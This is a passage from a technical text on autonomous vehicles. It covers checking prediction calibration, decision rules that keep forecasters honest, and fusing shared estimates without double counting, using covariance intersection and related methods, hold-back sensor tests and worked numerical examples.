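Hudson proves that with this scoring and this decision rule, the decision-maker chooses its preferred option in every equilibrium. He assumes that all the predictors know the true probabilities and that the decision-maker keeps to the rule. With exactly two predictors, the decision-maker can instead average their forecasts if its preferences satisfy a standard condition that expected-utility maximisers meet. The predictors have only a weak incentive to be honest about the options not chosen, so those forecasts may still be wrong. Honesty becomes strictly best for every option if the decision-maker instead chooses an option on which the predictors disagree whenever there is one. But even slight noise in the forecasts would then make it choose almost at random, which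 is unacceptable for a car.

In Hudson's experiments in a toy environment, training on the competitive score improved both predictions and decisions, and could remove manipulation that a model had already learned. Two predictors for A would never know the true probabilities, so the theorem doesn't apply to them exactly. The score is still a useful check, because a predictor that reduces its error by making B stop gains no advantage over a competitor that also predicts B will stop.

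### What the monitor should record

A's engineers can detect an interaction shift only if they store, with each prediction and outcome, the software version, the kind of counterpart and whether the two vehicles interacted. The next table gives an example in which 15% of encounters involve interaction.

| Software | Coverage without interaction | Coverage with interaction | Overall coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
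| Old release | 97.5% | 95% | 97.1% |
| New release | 97.5% | 81% | 95.0% |

The new release meets a 95% limit overall, but its prediction regions miss nearly one in five outcomes when the other driver reacts, so a monitor that keeps a single running total would not raise an alarm.

The engineers have to define "interaction" by what A knew when it made the prediction. For example, they could count an encounter if B had a clear view of A and both were due at the junction within three seconds of each other. If they counted only encounters in which B braked, they would select cases by outcome, and even a perfectly calibrated estimator could appear to fail.

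They should separate human drivers from automated vehicles, and group the automated ones by manufacturer and software version, because an update can change the behaviour of thousands of cars overnight. When A meets another car from its own fleet, a new release changes both cars at once. Two releases, three kinds of counterpart and two interaction classes make 12 groups. By the earlier counting rule, showing that predictions in each group miss less than 5% of the time takes at least 12 × 59 = 708 encounters.

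The records should also include A's plan and its prediction of what B would do under the alternative plan. A can't check that prediction in the same encounter, but when two plans are equally safe, such as waiting one second or two, it can choose between them at random. Any systematic difference in how drivers respond to the two plans is then caused by A's choice, not by traffic conditions that would otherwise have influenced that choice.

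If a second forecaster is available, the engineers can add a *cross-calibration test*, which checks whether each forecaster is calibrated among the cases where the other made a particular forecast. In the earlier sepsis example, the forecaster that predicted 50% for every patient was calibrated overall. If a second forecaster predicts 80% for the women and 20% for the men, the second passes this test and the first fails, because the first is 30 percentage points too low whenever the second predicts 80%.

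A forecaster who knows the true probabilities is sure to pass the test, whatever the other forecasters predict. Forecasters who don't know them fail unless the true distribution belongs to a set that is small in a precise mathematical sense. The test is therefore harder to pass without that knowledge than an ordinary calibration test. A related version prevents several uninformed forecasters from all passing when no informed one is present, but it sometimes fails an informed forecaster.

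If two vehicles predict each other, and B is automated and shares its forecasts, the test can also group A's results by what B predicted A would do. Suppose A's regions cover 96% of outcomes when B predicted that A would wait, but only 83% when B predicted that A would go. A's predictor is then missing the effect of B's forecasts on B's behavior, and the engineers can give it B's forecast as an input.

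## Combining estimates without counting the same evidence twice

Vehicles that share forecasts can also share estimates of what they see. Suppose a third car, C, is waiting on the far side of the junction and exchanges estimates of B's position with A. If the two cars' errors are independent, the standard rule adds the inverses of their variances:

1/P = 1/P₁ + 1/P₂.

Now suppose A sends C an estimate of B's position with a variance of 4 square metres. A lorry blocks C's view of B, so C adopts A's estimate and passes it on. The estimate comes back to A through a roadside unit, labelled as C's. If A treats it as new evidence, it adds the inverse variances, 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, and gets a variance of 2. But A has averaged a number with itself, so the true variance is still 4.

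Engineers call this *double counting*, rumour propagation or data incest. If A and C both send and combine at the same moment, each further exchange halves the claimed variance again, to 1, 0.5 and so on. Li (2026), in *State Estimation*, calculates that if the two take turns instead, the claimed variance falls to 1/2, 1/3, 1/5, 1/8 and then 1/13 of the original. After these five exchanges it is 0.31, and a region of two claimed standard deviations contains B in 42% of cases instead of 95%. The car's filter also gives new readings too little weight. With a radar variance of 12, it moves only 2.5% of the way towards the next reading, when it should move 25%.

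Errors can be correlated even if no message comes back to its sender. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Obstacle Detection and Tracking in a Maritime Scenario* (2026) lists shared starting estimates, overlapping observations and common motion models as further causes. For example, two cars that use the same model of how drivers brake will both mispredict a driver who brakes differently.

### Covariance intersection

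In 1997 Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann proposed a rule that is safe whatever the correlation. *Covariance intersection* (CI) gives the two estimates weights that add up to 1:

P⁻¹ = ωP₁⁻¹ + (1 − ω)P₂⁻¹

x = P × [ωP₁⁻¹x₁ + (1 − ω)P₂⁻¹x₂]

Here x₁ and x₂ are the estimates and ω is between 0 and 1. Engineers usually choose the ω that minimizes either the total variance or the determinant of P.

The combined error is a weighted sum of the two original errors. Call its two terms u and v. For any values of u and v,

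u²/ω + v²/(1 − ω) − (u + v)² = [(1 − ω)u − ωv]² / [ω(1 − ω)],

which is never negative. The average of (u + v)², the true variance, is therefore at most the average of u²/ω + v²/(1 − ω), which doesn't depend on how u and v are correlated. This upper limit is the variance that the combination would have if the errors were independent and their variances were P₁/ω and P₂/(1 − ω). So CI enlarges both variances and then combines the estimates as if they were independent. The same argument works for matrices, and the result is conservative in the matrix sense defined earlier.

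For A and C, ω = ½ enlarges both variances from 4 to 8, and the combined variance is 4. That is correct if C only repeated A's estimate. If C had its own clear view of B and an independent error, the average of the two estimates would have a variance of 2, but CI would still return 4. With ten independent cars, the correct variance would be 0.4, and CI would again return 4. The combined estimate may therefore be more accurate than its reported variance indicates, but A's planner can't use accuracy that the reported variance doesn't reflect.

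When the state is a single number, CI picks the estimate with the smaller variance, as Forsling, Noack and Hendeby (2024) point out in *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection*. This makes one overconfident agent dangerous. If C claims a variance of 1 when its true variance is 9, A discards its own better estimate and adopts C's. CI preserves conservatism only if both inputs are conservative.

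CI is more useful when the agents are good at measuring different things. Suppose A's variances are 1 along B's road and 16 across it, and C's are 16 and 1. CI gives 1.88 in each direction, which is twice the 0.94 that would be correct if their errors were independent, but far better overall than either car's estimate alone.

Trumpf, Zamani and Manzie (2025) prove in *Conservative fusion of unbiased partial state estimates* that no other conservative, unbiased linear rule does better than CI for two estimates with unknown correlation, even if each covers only part of the state. Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues note in *Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations* that CI isn't necessarily the best for three or more. *Decentralised possibilistic inference with applications to target tracking* (2022) found that averaging rules of this kind overestimated the uncertainty,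 sometimes by orders of magnitude, in a tracking simulation with weakly informative sensors.

### Using partial knowledge of the correlation

Engineers can claim less uncertainty than CI does only if they know something about what the agents share. *Split covariance intersection*, which Li describes in detail, divides each variance into a part that may be correlated with other estimates and a part known to be independent, and enlarges only the first. Suppose that 1 of the 4 square metres in each car's variance may come from a map that both cars use, and the other 3 come from each car's own sensor noise. With ω = ½, each variance becomes 1/0.5 + 3 = 5, and the combined variance is 2.5, which is the exact value if the map errors are identical.

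Agents have to update the labels after every exchange. Once A and C hold each other's estimates, the sensor noise is common to both, so they have to move it to the correlated part before combining estimates again.

Noack, Sijs and colleagues, in *Decentralized Data Fusion with Inverse Covariance Intersection*, deal with estimates that contain some common information of unknown size. That information can't be more precise than either estimate, which limits how much the rule has to subtract:

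P⁻¹ = P₁⁻¹ + P₂⁻¹ − [ωP₁ + (1 − ω)P₂]⁻¹

In the example with variances of 1 and 16, this gives a variance of 1.06 in each direction, compared with 1.88 for CI. When the quantity being estimated is a single number, the two methods give the same answer.

How tight a bound can be depends on what the estimates share. *Dual Approach to Inverse Covariance Intersection Fusion* (2025) shows that when estimates share an identical noise instead of common information, the best single bound is no better than CI's. However, Cros, Amblard and colleagues (2024), in *Split Covariance Intersection with Correlated Components for Distributed Estimation*, use one common noise, the random part of the motion that all agents observe. Funk, Dagan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Structure for Optimal Multi-Agent Bayesian Decentralized Estimation*, replace CI's single weight with several, which gives tighter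 bounds when engineers know which parts of the problem are independent. All these methods lose their guarantee if the assumed independence is wrong, so they are better suited to errors from sensor noise than to errors from assumptions about drivers.

### Keeping track of where evidence came from

Agents that know exactly what they share can subtract it. If P₀ is the covariance of the shared estimate,

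P⁻¹ = P₁⁻¹ + P₂⁻¹ − P₀⁻¹.

Suppose agents A and C start from a shared estimate with a variance of 4, and each adds its own reading, also with a variance of 4. Each then has an estimate with a variance of 2. Adding the inverses of their variances and subtracting the inverse of the shared estimate's variance gives 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/4 = 3/4, or a variance of 1.33, which is right for three independent pieces of evidence. Treating the two estimates as independent would give a variance of 1, and covariance intersection (CI) would give 2.

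A *channel filter* stores, for each link between two agents, an estimate of the information both agents already have, so that it isn't counted twice. If messages can travel by several routes, the agents have to record where every piece of information came from, as *Decentralized Gaussian Mixture Fusion through Unified Quotient Approximations* (2019) explains. Forsling, Noack and Hendeby think keeping such records quickly becomes impossible in a large network of vehicles, pedestrians and roadside stations.

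Lost messages also corrupt the records. If A sends C a message that is lost, A counts its contents as shared and C doesn't, so A later subtracts too much and becomes too cautious. It is worse if C received the message but A has recorded it as lost, because A will then count its own evidence twice when C replies. *Nonlinear Heterogeneous Bayesian Decentralized Data Fusion* (2022) compared channel filters with a form of CI in 50 simulations. CI, which keeps no record of what was shared, was relatively insensitive to losing half the messages.

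### Two robots that locate each other

In *cooperative localisation*, robots without satellite positioning improve their position estimates by measuring one another. *Robust Cooperative Localization in Featureless Environments* (Khosravi, Ventura and Basiri, 2026) simulates two such robots. Both counted their wheel turns, and one also had a laser scanner that measured the range and bearing to the other. The table gives results with outliers removed, including the estimation error test (NEES) and the innovation test (NIS) described earlier.

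| Treatment of correlation | Position error | NEES, expected 3 | NIS, expected 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored, robots updated in turn | 0.140 m | 13.97 | 3.31 |
| Ignored, robots updated together | 0.148 m | 15.39 | 3.30 |
| Covariance intersection | 0.183 m | 1.99 | 0.88 |
| Tracked by a central computer | 0.220 m | 0.70 | 3.59 |
| Tracked, using every third measurement | 0.223 m | 0.69 | 3.47 |

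The methods that ignored correlation had the smallest errors, but those errors were more than twice as large as their reported uncertainty implied. With outliers left in, the NEES of these methods rose to 36 and 42. CI's NEES rose to 5.17, so it became overconfident too, probably because the outliers made its inputs overconfident. In theory, the central computer should have had the smallest error. It did not, which suggests a problem with the model or the tuning. The accuracy ranking is weak evidence because there were only five runs per condition, but the difference in NEES is much larger and appears in both conditions.

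A moving robot can compute the NIS but not the NEES. The last column shows that the NIS would not have exposed the two overconfident methods, since it was slightly lower for them than for the two that tracked correlations. One likely reason is that the robots measured only each other. If both position estimates are a metre too far east, the predicted range and bearing between the robots don't change, so the error doesn't affect the innovations.

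### Why agreement is weak evidence

Agreement among a group's members does not show that their estimates are conservative. Suppose A and C each have an estimate with a true variance of 4, part of which comes from an error they share. If they combine their estimates as if they were independent, they will agree on a variance of 2, which is too low because averaging does not reduce the shared error.

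| Shared part of each variance | Average squared disagreement | Claimed variance after combining | True variance after combining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m² | 8 m² | 2 m² | 2 m² |
| 2 m² | 4 m² | 2 m² | 3 m² |
| 3 m² | 2 m² | 2 m² | 3.5 m² |
| 4 m² | 0 m² | 2 m² | 4 m² |

As the cars share more, they agree more closely and their combined estimate becomes more overconfident. A one-sided test that flags only large disagreements would pass every row, and the last row would pass most easily.

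Disagreement well below the expected 8 square metres is a warning that either the cars share errors or both overstate their uncertainty. A revision test with a lower limit also detects a pure echo. In Li's example, the claimed variance falls from 4 to 0.31 while the estimate doesn't change.

Neither sign shows how large the true error is. To estimate that, the monitor needs a measurement that hasn't entered the estimate, directly or indirectly, and whose error is independent of the errors already in it. A's next radar reading is new, but if the radar has a constant bias, that bias is already in the estimate. A reading that C has already shared isn't new, even if A receives it directly from C for the first time.

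### Holding back a sensor or an agent

A group can create such a measurement by keeping one source out of its estimate:

1. Choose a sensor that doesn't depend on the map, calibration or software that the others share.
2. Record its readings, but don't let any agent use or forward them before the comparison.
3. Compute (reading − estimate)² / (P + R), where P is the group's claimed variance and R is the held-back sensor's variance.
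4. Average the result over independent encounters and compare it with 1, as in the innovation test.

Suppose five cars' estimates each have a variance of 4, of which 3 comes from a shared map error. Combining them as if they were independent gives a claimed variance of 4/5 = 0.8, but the true variance is 3 + 1/5 = 3.2. Checking the combined estimate against a separately surveyed roadside sensor with a variance of 1 gives an average test value of (3.2 + 1)/(0.8 + 1), or 2.3. With Gaussian errors, a test at the 5% level detects the understated variance after 20 encounters about 86% of the time. With a sensor variance of 12, it does so only about 15% of the time, so the sensor held back for the test should be precise. The encounters also need to be at different junctions, because the map error at any one junction is the same every time.

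Holding back a precise sensor makes the estimate worse during the test. To avoid this, the group can run a second estimator without that sensor and use it only for the monitor, while the planner still uses all the sensors. This works only if every agent keeps the two data streams separate, because one forwarded message would bring the held-back readings into the second estimator. A simpler option is to hold the sensor back in a random tenth of encounters, and only where A has room to wait. The 20 comparisons then take about 200 encounters.

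To hold back an agent such as C, the others combine their estimates without C's messages, and C keeps a separate estimate based only on its own sensors. The monitor divides the squared difference between the two estimates by the sum of their claimed variances. A large result is good evidence of a fault, but a small one is reassuring only if C's sources are separate, because an error that both estimates share cancels out of the difference. A car from another manufacturer, with its own map and sensors, is therefore a better choice to hold back than one from the same fleet.

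Graf (2026), in *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics*, accepts that engineers can measure a sensor's contribution by turning it off and seeing what gets worse, but objects that this takes a lot of resources, has to be repeated for every configuration and doesn't show which parts of the state the sensor supported. He instead uses the sensor models to calculate how much of the information about each direction of the state comes from each of two sources. The shares are exact only if the sources' errors are independent, and Graf says that in groups they routinely aren't. The calculation can still help engineers plan a hold-back test. For example, if C's radar is the group's only good source for B's speed, the estimate made without it will be too vague to test, and the group needs another sensor.
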